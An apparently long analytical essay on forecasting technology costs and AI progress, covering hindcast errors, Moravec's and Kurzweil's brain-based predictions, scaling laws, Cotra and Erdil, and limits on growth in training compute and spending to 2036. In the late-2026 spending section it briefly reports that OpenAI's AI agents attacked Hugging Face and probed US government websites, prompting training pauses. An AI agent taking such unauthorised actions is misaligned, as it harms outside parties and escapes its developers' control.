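A ten-year hindcast based on five annual changes needs at least 16 years of data, and only 26 of the 53 technologies have that many. Only nine have the 26 years needed for a 20-year hindcast. Judging by the lengths of the series, Farmer and Lafond had 121 20-year forecasts, of which 54 were for American milk and 25 for transistors and computer memory. Hindcasts from the same series overlap, so the number of independent tests is smaller.

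To check for these problems, they gave every technology equal weight and, separately, removed half the technologies at random. Neither change made a major difference to the results. They also simulated datasets with the same lengths and overlaps to see how much the errors would vary by chance. These checks make it less likely that one long series drives the result, but they can't correct for failed technologies that nobody recorded.

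### Trend breaks

The hindcasts cover periods in which trends changed, so the observed errors include the effects of those breaks. But the model has no separate rule for breaks, so it treats a lasting slowdown as a run of unfavorable random shocks around an unchanged rate. Farmer and Lafond argue that breaks in their data were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible.

Memory and disks show how the method performs when a trend breaks sharply. Suppose a forecaster in 2010 had used the drift, K and record length that Farmer and Lafond report for each.

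| | Median ten-year fall in cost | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, θ = 0.63 | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 90-fold | 6 to 1,400 | 2 to 3,700 | about 5-fold |
| Hard disks | 330-fold | 24 to 4,600 | 10 to 11,000 | about 5-fold |

The actual figures use the slower rates of decline after 2010. With independent shocks, both outcomes fall below the range. With correlated shocks, the range includes the outcome for memory but not the one for disks, even after adjusting disk prices for inflation. These two cases are a deliberately hard test because their trends are known to have slowed, and even a correct 95% range should miss one outcome in 20. But the range that includes the outcome for memory runs from 2-fold to 3,700-fold, which would have been of little use to anyone planning a data centre.

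A break also makes it harder to decide how much past data to use. If y fell by 0.45 a year for 20 years and then by 0.16 a year for ten, the average over the 30 years is 0.35, more than twice the current rate. A forecaster who uses only the last ten years gets the new rate right, but loses the greater accuracy of a longer record if the slowdown proves temporary.

Knowing the physical causes can help with this decision. Engineers knew why small magnetic grains lose their state, and a forecaster who considered this could have given more weight to slow growth. Farmer and Lafond likewise want forecasters to use their method alongside expert opinion. They also note the risk of relying on experts alone, citing forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023)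 reviews 25 studies that extrapolated technology trends and concludes that no method is generally accepted as the best.

### Cost and ability

Farmer and Lafond forecast cost because they had data on it and could compare it across technologies. But cost leaves out much of what changes in a product. The television sets in their sample improved greatly in quality while their price fell, and they had no practical way to adjust every series for such changes. Nagy and colleagues make the same point about transistors: a transistor in a modern chip may perform very differently from a separate transistor of the past.

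The formula can estimate how many more transistors a dollar will buy in ten years, but not how many a particular task requires or whether anyone will know how to use them for it. A wider range around the cost does not account for either of these unknowns.

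## Why more computing power did not fix the date of new abilities

Forecasters have long used the human brain to estimate how much computing an intelligent machine would need. The best-known versions of this argument come from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author. They rely on three premises:

- The brain does the equivalent of N operations a second.
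- A machine that fast will cost $1,000, or some other affordable sum, in year Y.
- Once researchers can afford such machines, they will soon write programs that make them as capable as people.

If all three are true, human-level machines should arrive in about year Y.

### The brain's speed and the price of matching it

Moravec started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the cost of one such detection at about 100 computer instructions, so matching the retina takes

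1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.

Estimates of the human brain's computing power depend heavily on the method. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his first estimate, in the 1970s, was one trillion calculations per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons instead of volume and got 10 trillion. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 20 quadrillion.

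Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's last one, but if computing per dollar grows by 50% a year, it grows 200-fold in only 13 years. The argument is appealing partly because even a poor estimate of N seems to give a fairly precise date.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Expected price and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion | $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Early: $699 in 2017 |
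| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 by about 2030 | Early: about $1,000 in 1998 money by 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 20 quadrillion | $4,000 by 2019 | Too high by a factor of roughly 40 to 300 |

The outcomes are peak speeds of Nvidia graphics cards at list price. The GTX 1080 Ti of 2017 could do 11 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The RTX 5090 of 2025 could do 105 trillion and cost $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. The comparison somewhat favors Moravec's forecast, because it leaves out the price of the rest of the computer and graphics cards reach these speeds only in highly parallel work.

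The $4,000 in Kurzweil's prediction was worth about $6,000 in 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, compares his figure with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion operations per second, nearly 2,000 times fewer than he predicted. Graphics cards were much better value. $6,000 bought five RTX 2080 Ti cards, which together did 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or about eight times as many in 16-bit matrix arithmetic.

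The two forecasters assumed very different growth rates. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec mentions a $1,600 laptop that ran more than 500 million instructions per second. Reaching his target from there by 2030 required growth of about 50% a year, close to the long-run average. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a trillion calculations per second in 2009, so his 2019 figure required a 5,000-fold gain per dollar in ten years, or 134% a year. He believed that the growth rate would keep rising. Instead, AI Impacts found that from about 2011 to 2017 the lowest price of 32-bit arithmetic was falling at a rate of only tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

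### Why intelligent programs did not follow automatically

Moravec opens *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online preview of his 1998 book, by claiming that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". His main evidence was a long period of stagnation. From 1960 to 1990 computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but AI researchers kept working on machines that ran about a million instructions per second, because they had little money and their numbers kept growing. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998. Programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles over long distances.

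Methods changed as computers got faster. Early programs for reading print used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while later ones learned from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Faster machines made this kind of learning practical, so the effect of speed can't be separated from that of the new methods and data using the historical record alone. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

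Supercomputers provide a partial test. They passed Moravec's 100 trillion operations per second in 2005 and Kurzweil's 20 quadrillion in 2012, and none of them came close to human intelligence. Moravec had anticipated this. He argued that nobwould use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do, so AI research had to wait for cheap ones. His point about access to hardware is fair, but it also means that the date depends on budgets and priorities.

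Moravec and Kurzweil both allowed for a delay between powerful enough hardware and human-level AI. Moravec expected the hardware by about 2030, but in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Kurzweil expected the hardware in 2019 and human-level AI in 2029. No trend in the price of computing can show which delay is right, 20 years or ten.

### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

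Kurzweil's 1999 book makes many predictions for specific years, and several people have scored them. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 and counted 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct". Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and had two groups of volunteers rate them. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports the results. He later did the same with 105 statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu scored a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, most of them for 2009 and 2019.

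| Scored by | Predictions for | Correct or mostly correct | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% (another 12% partly correct) |
| Armstrong's first group | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong's second group | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | mostly 2009 and 2019 | 7% | 93% |

When Kurzweil graded his own predictions, he counted one as "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a couple of years. He had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and defended this by pointing to one that IBM planned to start up in 2012. The fastest machine in late 2010 had about an eighth of that speed.

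Kurzweil also interpreted his own predictions generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and counted this as correct because people carried phones in their jacket pockets and wore music players as pins. He scored "cables are disappearing" as correct because some devices had become wireless. Luu scored it as false because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022.

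Luu scored predictions with several parts more strictly than Armstrong did. He marked the prediction that neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve by imitating evolution) would be in wide use by 2019 as false, because only neural networks were. Armstrong scored each part separately, which can reward obvious predictions. One of his volunteers complained about a prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but local roads would still be mostly conventional, which counted as one miss and one hit.

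Luu also objected to how Armstrong combined the 2019 ratings. Armstrong added up all the individual ratings, 12% of which were "true", but only three of the 105 statements had an average rating that rounded to "true". However, averaging pulls statements towards the middle of the scale whenever volunteers disagree, so it also makes clear misses rarer. Averages were near "false" for 32 statements, or 30%, compared with 52% of individual ratings. Luu is right that sums can mislead when people choose which statements to rate, but this matters less for 2019, when most volunteers rated all 105.

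None of these hit rates accounts for how hard the predictions were. Several of the predictions that Luu scored as correct were safe, such as that the world economy would not collapse. The percentages are weak evidence of Kurzweil's skill without scores for other forecasters on the same questions.

### Hardware and what people do with it

Kurzweil's predictions are easier to judge if we separate those about computing speed from those about how people would use it. He predicted that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations per second in 2009. This was correct if we count peak arithmetic speed, since some graphics cards under $400 did more than twice that. Luu did not score this prediction because Kurzweil had not defined a calculation. The corresponding prediction for 2019 was far too high, but we can calculate the error from hardware prices.

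Predictions about how people will use computers depend on much more than computing speed. Kurzweil expected people to dictate most of their text by 2009. That required accurate speech recognition, which Luu dates to about 2013, when neural networks became good enough. It also required people to prefer speaking to typing, and most still typed in 2019, when recognition was good and cheap. Kurzweil also predicted that people would routinely experience convincing touch over long distances in 2019, but neither the technology nor the demand was close to sufficient. Remote meetings became routine for many office workers in 2020 because of a pandemic.

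Predictions about particular hardware also failed. Kurzweil expected most computing in 2019 to run on lattices of carbon nanotubes, but chips were still made of silicon. In a 2020 comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, one reader argued that Kurzweil had done better on software, since speech recognition and translation had recently reached roughly the quality he described. Those abilities arrived about ten years late, through learning methods that nobody could have predicted from chip prices.

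### Chess compared with vision and language

Chess fits the hardware argument best. Moravec reports that the rating of the best chess programs rose steadily from about 800 in 1956, the level of a weak beginner, to over 2700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Over the same period, the number of move sequences the machines could examine rose ten-million-fold.

Exponential growth in speed produced steady growth in strength because each further half-move (a move by one player) that a chess program looks ahead multiplies its work. A player usually has about 35 legal moves, and with a standard shortcut that skips hopeless lines, each further half-move takes about six times as much work. A ten-million-fold increase in speed therefore adds about nine half-moves. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead 14 half-moves on average. If speed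 had been the only cause, each doubling would have added about 80 rating points. The true figure is lower because programmers also improved how the machines evaluated positions and gave them stored openings and endings.

Kurzweil predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the chess champion by 1998, and was off by only a year. He could predict the date this closely because chess has exact rules, a clear definition of winning and a rating scale, and because extra speed directly allows a deeper search.

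Moravec also used Deep Blue to support his estimate of the brain's computing speed. Its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that share, so a very different estimate could have passed the same test.

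Vision had no similar recipe, because nobody could write down rules for recognising a dog in any position and light. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network called AlexNet to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right answer was among its top five guesses for about 85% of the test photographs, compared with 74% for the next-best team. Training took less than a week on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each.

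AlexNet needed three things together: its main training method, which was worked out in the 1980s; graphics cards, which became easy to use for general calculations from about 2006; and a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, which became available around 2010. Language models similarly needed huge amounts of text from the web and, from 2017, the transformer, a network design that makes good use of parallel chips. Even a forecaster in 1998 who knew every chip price up to 2012 could not have worked out that image recognition would improve so sharply that year.

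### What scaling laws added after 2020

Scaling laws gave forecasters a measured link between computing power and performance. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each predicted the next token. Their measure was the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero. When the size of the model and the amount of text grew along with the training compute C (the total number of calculations used in training), the loss was roughly proportional to

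C^(−0.05).

Ten times as much training compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much lowers it by about 29%. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training text. They also added a floor to the predicted loss, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

With such a formula, a laboratory can train small models and predict the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it. The formula doesn't show when a particular ability will appear, because the loss averages over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with a specific task such as proving a theorem. Abilities can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model has to get all of them right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of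 the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time.

A scaling law also describes only one way of building and training a model. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, notes that mathematical performance jumped when developers let models do more calculation before answering. A formula that links training compute to prediction error does not include this extra calculation.

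### Cotra's forecast from training compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt to use computing power to predict when AI would arrive. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how many calculations the training would take, rather than how fast a machine must run, as Moravec and Kurzweil had.

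Her possible answers ranged from about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly what a brain does while a person grows up, to about 10⁴¹, an estimate for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Estimates based on neural networks fell in between. She then forecast the price of computing, the money developers would spend and the efficiency of their algorithms to get a probability for every year. According to a summary that Luu quotes, she put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

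Luu objects that the result depends too much on one uncertain number, the improvement in computing per dollar after 2025. The model's probability of transformative AI is 34% with no improvement and 88% with unlimited improvement. Cotra's main assumption was a millionfold gain. Luu sees no good reason to expect that much, and points out that Cotra was not an expert on chips. At the 33% annual improvement that Epoch AI found for graphics processors up to 2021, a millionfold gain would take 48 years, far longer than anyone has tracked the price-performance of such chips.

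In 2022, two years after her original forecast, Cotra moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040. She did so mainly because she had come to think that a less capable system would be enough, one that could automate AI research itself, and because she had seen neural networks keep improving as they grew. Hardware prices mattered less to the change, and these judgements about AI could not be settled by looking at the price of computing.

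### Extending abilities or reasoning from the brain

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, compared two ways of forecasting AI. One is to extrapolate from the abilities AI has already shown. The other is to estimate how hard a task is from what the brain needs to do it, how much training data exists and how hard feedback is to get. He thinks extrapolation often works better for tasks AI can already do at some basic level, but he prefers to reason from difficulty for tasks it cannot do at all.

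Erdil's main evidence is a series of forecasts that were too low. In a 2013 paper on which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne argued that computers could do only tasks for which a programmer could write rules. A 2016 table of AI's abilities by the AI researcher Andrew Ng omitted answering questions, creating images, programming and mathematics, all of which AI models could do by 2025. Erdil also criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% in ten years. Acemoglu assumed that language models could affect about 20% of work, that automating 23% of that would be profitable, and that this would cut the cost of those tasks by about 15%. Erdil considers these assumptions reasonable for slightly better language models, but not for AI that gains new abilities over a decade.

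Erdil's alternative starts from the fact that the brain exists. He puts its speed at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 30, so 10²⁴ FLOP should be enough for training, given a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. The largest AI models passed that amount around 2023, so Erdil concluded that they lacked such an algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP, a limit he derives from thermodynamics.

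He assumed that finding such an algorithm could take anywhere from 10³⁰ FLOP, his upper limit for what developers had already used, to 10⁴⁵ FLOP, with every tenfold step equally likely. If the total grew 1,000-fold by 2030, it would cover three of those 15 steps, giving a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but thought the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 was higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

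The result is not very sensitive to the limits. Starting at 10²⁶, the low end of Erdil's range for past use, gives 16% before halving, and stopping at Cotra's 10⁴¹ gives 27%. The result depends much more on the assumption that finding an algorithm mainly takes enough computing. This is a new version of Moravec's assumption that programs follow hardware, although Erdil attaches a probability to it instead of a date.

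Neither method has a clearly better track record. Erdil picked forecasts that were too low, while the futurists whom Luu reviewed mostly expected too much. Kurzweil is Erdil's most famous example of someone reasoning from the brain. His hardware forecast for 2019 was far too high, and his date for human-level AI is still in the future. The forecasters who did best in Luu's review, such as Microsoft's managers in the 1990s, knew their field in detail and did not rely on one big idea.

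Erdil's failed examples also reflect which tasks people considered more than how well a measured trend can be extended, since neither Frey and Osborne nor Ng fitted a line to test scores. With several years of AI scores on a task, a forecaster can fit a trend and use past errors to put a range around it. But if every system scores close to zero, there is no trend to extend, and a rough probability such as Erdil's may be the best available.

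## What AI's growth is made of and how long each part can last

Training compute is one of the few AI trends with enough data to extend. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by almost 10 million. The 90% interval for the annual rate is 4-fold to 6-fold, which gives a ten-year increase of between 1 million-fold and 60 million-fold.

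### Cheaper computing and more money

The compute in a training run equals the money a developer spends on it times the computing that each dollar buys. The price-performance of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, so spending has to supply the remaining factor of

5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4

a year. This is close to Epoch AI's own estimate that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for about a quarter of the growth and extra money for the rest.

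Spending grew more slowly over a longer period. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). Compute also grew a little more slowly, at 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to spending too.

The extra money paid for more chips and longer training runs. In data going back to 2018, Epoch AI found that chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of runs 1.53-fold. Multiplied together, these give growth of 3.6-fold a year, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold annual growth in compute over the same period, because all three figures are known for only some of the models.

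Unlike AI, home computing grew almost entirely because computing got cheaper. Household budgets for a computer stayed roughly level or fell. The IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, without a screen or disk drive, and a complete Dell computer cost $809 in late 2005. If a family had raised its computer budget 3.4-fold every year from 1981, it would have spent about $300 million on the computer it bought in 1991.

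### Extending each part to 2036

Over ten years, cheaper computing would contribute a factor of 54, and spending would have to rise about 180,000-fold to supply the rest of the growth. The largest run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 350 million hours on H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $500 million. If spending on a run starts at $500 million in 2026, it would reach about $90 trillion in 2036. World output is now about $120 trillion a year. If spending grew at the slower rate that Cottier and colleagues measured, it would reach $3.2 trillion.

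The companies that build data centres face a similar problem. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Tom's Hardware had reported plans of about $725 billion after the first quarter, 77% more than in 2025. If spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would pass today's world output in 2035 and reach about $220 trillion in 2036.

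Electricity would run short as well. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had a power capacity of about 946 megawatts in September 2026. If the largest site's power doubled every year, it would reach about 970 gigawatts in 2036, more than a quarter of the 3,500 gigawatts or so that the whole world now generates on average. Power at a single site will probably grow more slowly than that. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have about 2.5 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028, which is about a doubling per year, but newer chips do more computing per watt, so power should grow more slowly than computing.

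OpenAI's total power use has grown faster than this. It had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If that capacity kept tripling each year, OpenAI would need all the world's electricity by the end of 2032.

The length of training runs will probably stop growing first. A developer who starts a long run commits to the chips and methods of the starting date, while a competitor who starts later can use better ones. Suppose a run has to finish by a fixed date and lasts L years. It delivers computing in proportion to L, but its chips and methods are worse by a factor of e^(−gL), where g is the logarithmic rate at which they improve. The product

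L × e^(−gL)

is largest when L = 1/g. If price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year and better methods cut the computing needed 3-fold a year, g is ln(1.49 × 3), or 1.5, and the best length is two-thirds of a year. Epoch AI's version of this calculation, which also allows for growing budgets, gives a ceiling of about nine months. It expects runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, growth of 5-fold a year would fall to about 3.3-fold, unless developers added chips even faster to make up for it.

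| Quantity | Level in 2026 | Growth per year | After ten years | Possible limit | Year it reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the largest runs | several months | 1.53-fold | 70 times as long | nine months | about 2027 |
| Power of the largest site | 0.95 GW | 2-fold | 970 GW | 22.5 GW, the capacity of the Three Gorges Dam | 2031 |
| Cost of the largest run | $500 million | 3.4-fold | $90 trillion | $730 billion, the four firms' capital spending in 2026 | 2032 |
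| OpenAI's power | 1.9 GW (end of 2025) | 3-fold | 110,000 GW | 3,500 GW, the world's electricity | 2032 |
| Capital spending of the four firms | $730 billion | 1.77-fold | $220 trillion | $30 trillion, all investment in the world | 2033 |

Most of these limits are generous. No economy would put all its investment, which now pays for homes, roads and factories, into data centres. If the four firms could spend at most 5% of world output, the trend in their spending would reach that limit in 2030. Even a limit ten times as high would delay the end of 3.4-fold annual growth by less than two years.

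### A growing share of the world's chips

The total computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, this requires spending to grow 68% a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 70% for the largest cloud companies. Training compute has been growing twice as fast as the supply of new chips, which is possible only while the largest training runs take a growing share of the world's capacity.

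A single training run could still use a much larger share of the world's AI computing power. AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025, and at 40% of peak speed they could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ operations in a year. Grok 4's training took about 0.25% of that. If the largest run's share doubled every year, it would reach 10% in about 2031 and 100% in 2034. Companies don't publish the size of their latest runs, so the largest run's share may already be higher than 0.25%.

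The companies behind the runs have less room to grow faster than the world's supply of computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If their computing grows 4-fold a year while the world's grows 3-fold, a combined share of 20% would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. After that, they couldn't grow much faster than the world's supply. To keep growing 4-fold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled every year, it would reach $128 trillion in 2034. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

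If spending stops rising, training compute can still grow as chips improve. The table assumes 5-fold growth until spending levels off and 1.49-fold afterwards.

| Spending stops rising in | Growth in training compute by 2036 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 54-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 2028 | 610-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 2030 | 6,800-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 2032 | 77,000-fold | 3.1-fold |
| After 2036 | 9.8 million-fold | 5-fold |

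A ten-year forecast of training compute depends mostly on how long investors will keep spending more, because each two-year delay in the spending slowdown multiplies the forecast by about 11.

### Spending and supply in late 2026

Investment was still growing in the autumn of 2026. Fitzgerald reports that the four firms spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The total for the year slipped slightly because a supplier was late delivering capacity to Microsoft. Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

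The firms are running out of spare cash, however. Their free cash flow, the cash left from the business after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Customers were more confident, and none of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their AI budgets.

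Even optimistic forecasts for 2027 have spending rising more slowly than in 2026. Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will probably spend about $1 trillion, 37% more than in 2026. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America estimates spending of up to $1,163 billion for the large cloud companies, which would be at most 59% more than the four firms' total for 2026. Newer buyers could add to this. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX, the owner of Colossus 2, plans to raise capital spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

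Some of the money does not buy computing in the same year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that part of it goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. A data centre of about one gigawatt takes around two years to build, so much of the 2026 spending will not affect training until 2028. The memory shortage also means that each dollar may buy less computing than the 49% trend implies.

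Developers can also choose to slow down. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. A temporary pause matters little over a decade, because it delays growth only by its own length. If compute grows 5-fold a year, a six-month pause reduces later compute by a factor of 2.2. A lasting agreement to train more slowly would break the trend, and nobody could predict its date from past compute.

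### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computing. If a model now needs a third of the training compute that an equally good one needed a year ago, algorithmic efficiency has grown 3-fold. Researchers often multiply this gain by the growth in training compute to get the growth in "effective compute". With compute growing 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold.

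Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. The 95% interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, is equivalent to a fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. Later work by Ho and colleagues, from December 2025, compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks and gave higher estimates. In the same month, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, suggested that the rate might be as high as 60-fold.

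The estimates differ partly because they hold different things constant. Ho's older study measures how well models predict text. Benchmark scores also improve when developers train models on worked solutions or teach them to reason in steps, even if the models hardly get better at predicting ordinary text.

MIRI's figure also measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls once some model has reached it. Suppose a laboratory builds the first model to pass a difficult test, and a year later a competitor passes it with a model that took a sixtieth of the compute. The competitor may have trained its model on the first model's answers, in which case the smaller model could not have come first. The saving is real for anyone who wants that ability with less compute, but a laboratory trying to reach a new level gets only part of it.

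Extending these rates for ten years gives almost arbitrary results. Growth of 3-fold a year compounds to 59,000-fold, and growth of 60-fold a year compounds to about 6 × 10¹⁷-fold, which is 10 trillion times as much. At the higher rate, a cheap calculator in 2036 could train the AI models of 2026 in a short time, so growth can't continue at that rate for the whole decade.

Algorithmic progress also depends partly on compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Final training runs account for a minority of what developers spend on computing for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Much of the rest pays for experiments and trial versions of models. If computing budgets stop growing, algorithmic efficiency, the other part of effective compute, may therefore improve more slowly too.

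### The cost of running the models

Developers can also improve test scores by spending more on each run of a model, for example by letting it write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. A chart of scores alone doesn't distinguish this extra spending from better technology. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues collected token prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; practice problems for AIME, a mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software.

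They then estimated how the price of running a test changed over time for models with the same score. For the best combinations of price and score, the price fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Competition and cheaper hardware caused part of the decline. To remove these effects, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can run and sell, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain was about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

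The rate depends heavily on the level of performance. On GPQA-Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. This may help explain why other estimates differ so much, since a study of recently reached abilities will find much faster progress than one of older abilities. The evidence for software progress is weak. It comes from only 19 models, and the range of uncertainty includes no progress at all.

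Reaching a given level of performance became much cheaper, but the average cost of running these benchmarks stayed level or rose because developers spent the savings on larger models that reasoned for longer. On SWE-bench Verified, the average cost rose only about 10% a year, but some models cost thousands of dollars to test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that much of the progress on benchmarks required more expensive models.

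Where the average bill in their data stayed level while scores rose, though, falling prices rather than higher spending must account for most of the average gain. Higher spending matters more for record scores, which often come from the most expensive runs. A forecast that extends record scores therefore assumes that somebody will keep paying for such runs, while a forecast for ordinary users depends more on the falling price of a given score.

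### The case for a slowdown

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This follows from the exponent of −0.05 in Kaplan's scaling law, since 2²⁰ is about a million. If compute grows 5-fold a year, one such halving takes almost nine years. If spending stopped rising and compute grew only because chips got cheaper, it would take 35.

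Ord also argues that recent progress drew on gains that are hard to repeat. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds, at first used only a small part of the total training compute, so developers could increase it quickly without a much larger budget. Once it uses about as much compute as the rest of training, increasing it further requires more total compute. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks with answers that a computer can check, so scores in mathematics and programming may overstate progress elsewhere. Spending more on each answer adds a cost every time someone uses the model.

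*Slowdown After 2028* makes a similar case from budgets and data, arguing that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 and that natural text will run out at about the same time. If the number of doublings per year fell to between a quarter and a third of today's, compute would grow 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year, about what cheaper chips can provide without more spending. At that rate, matching the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

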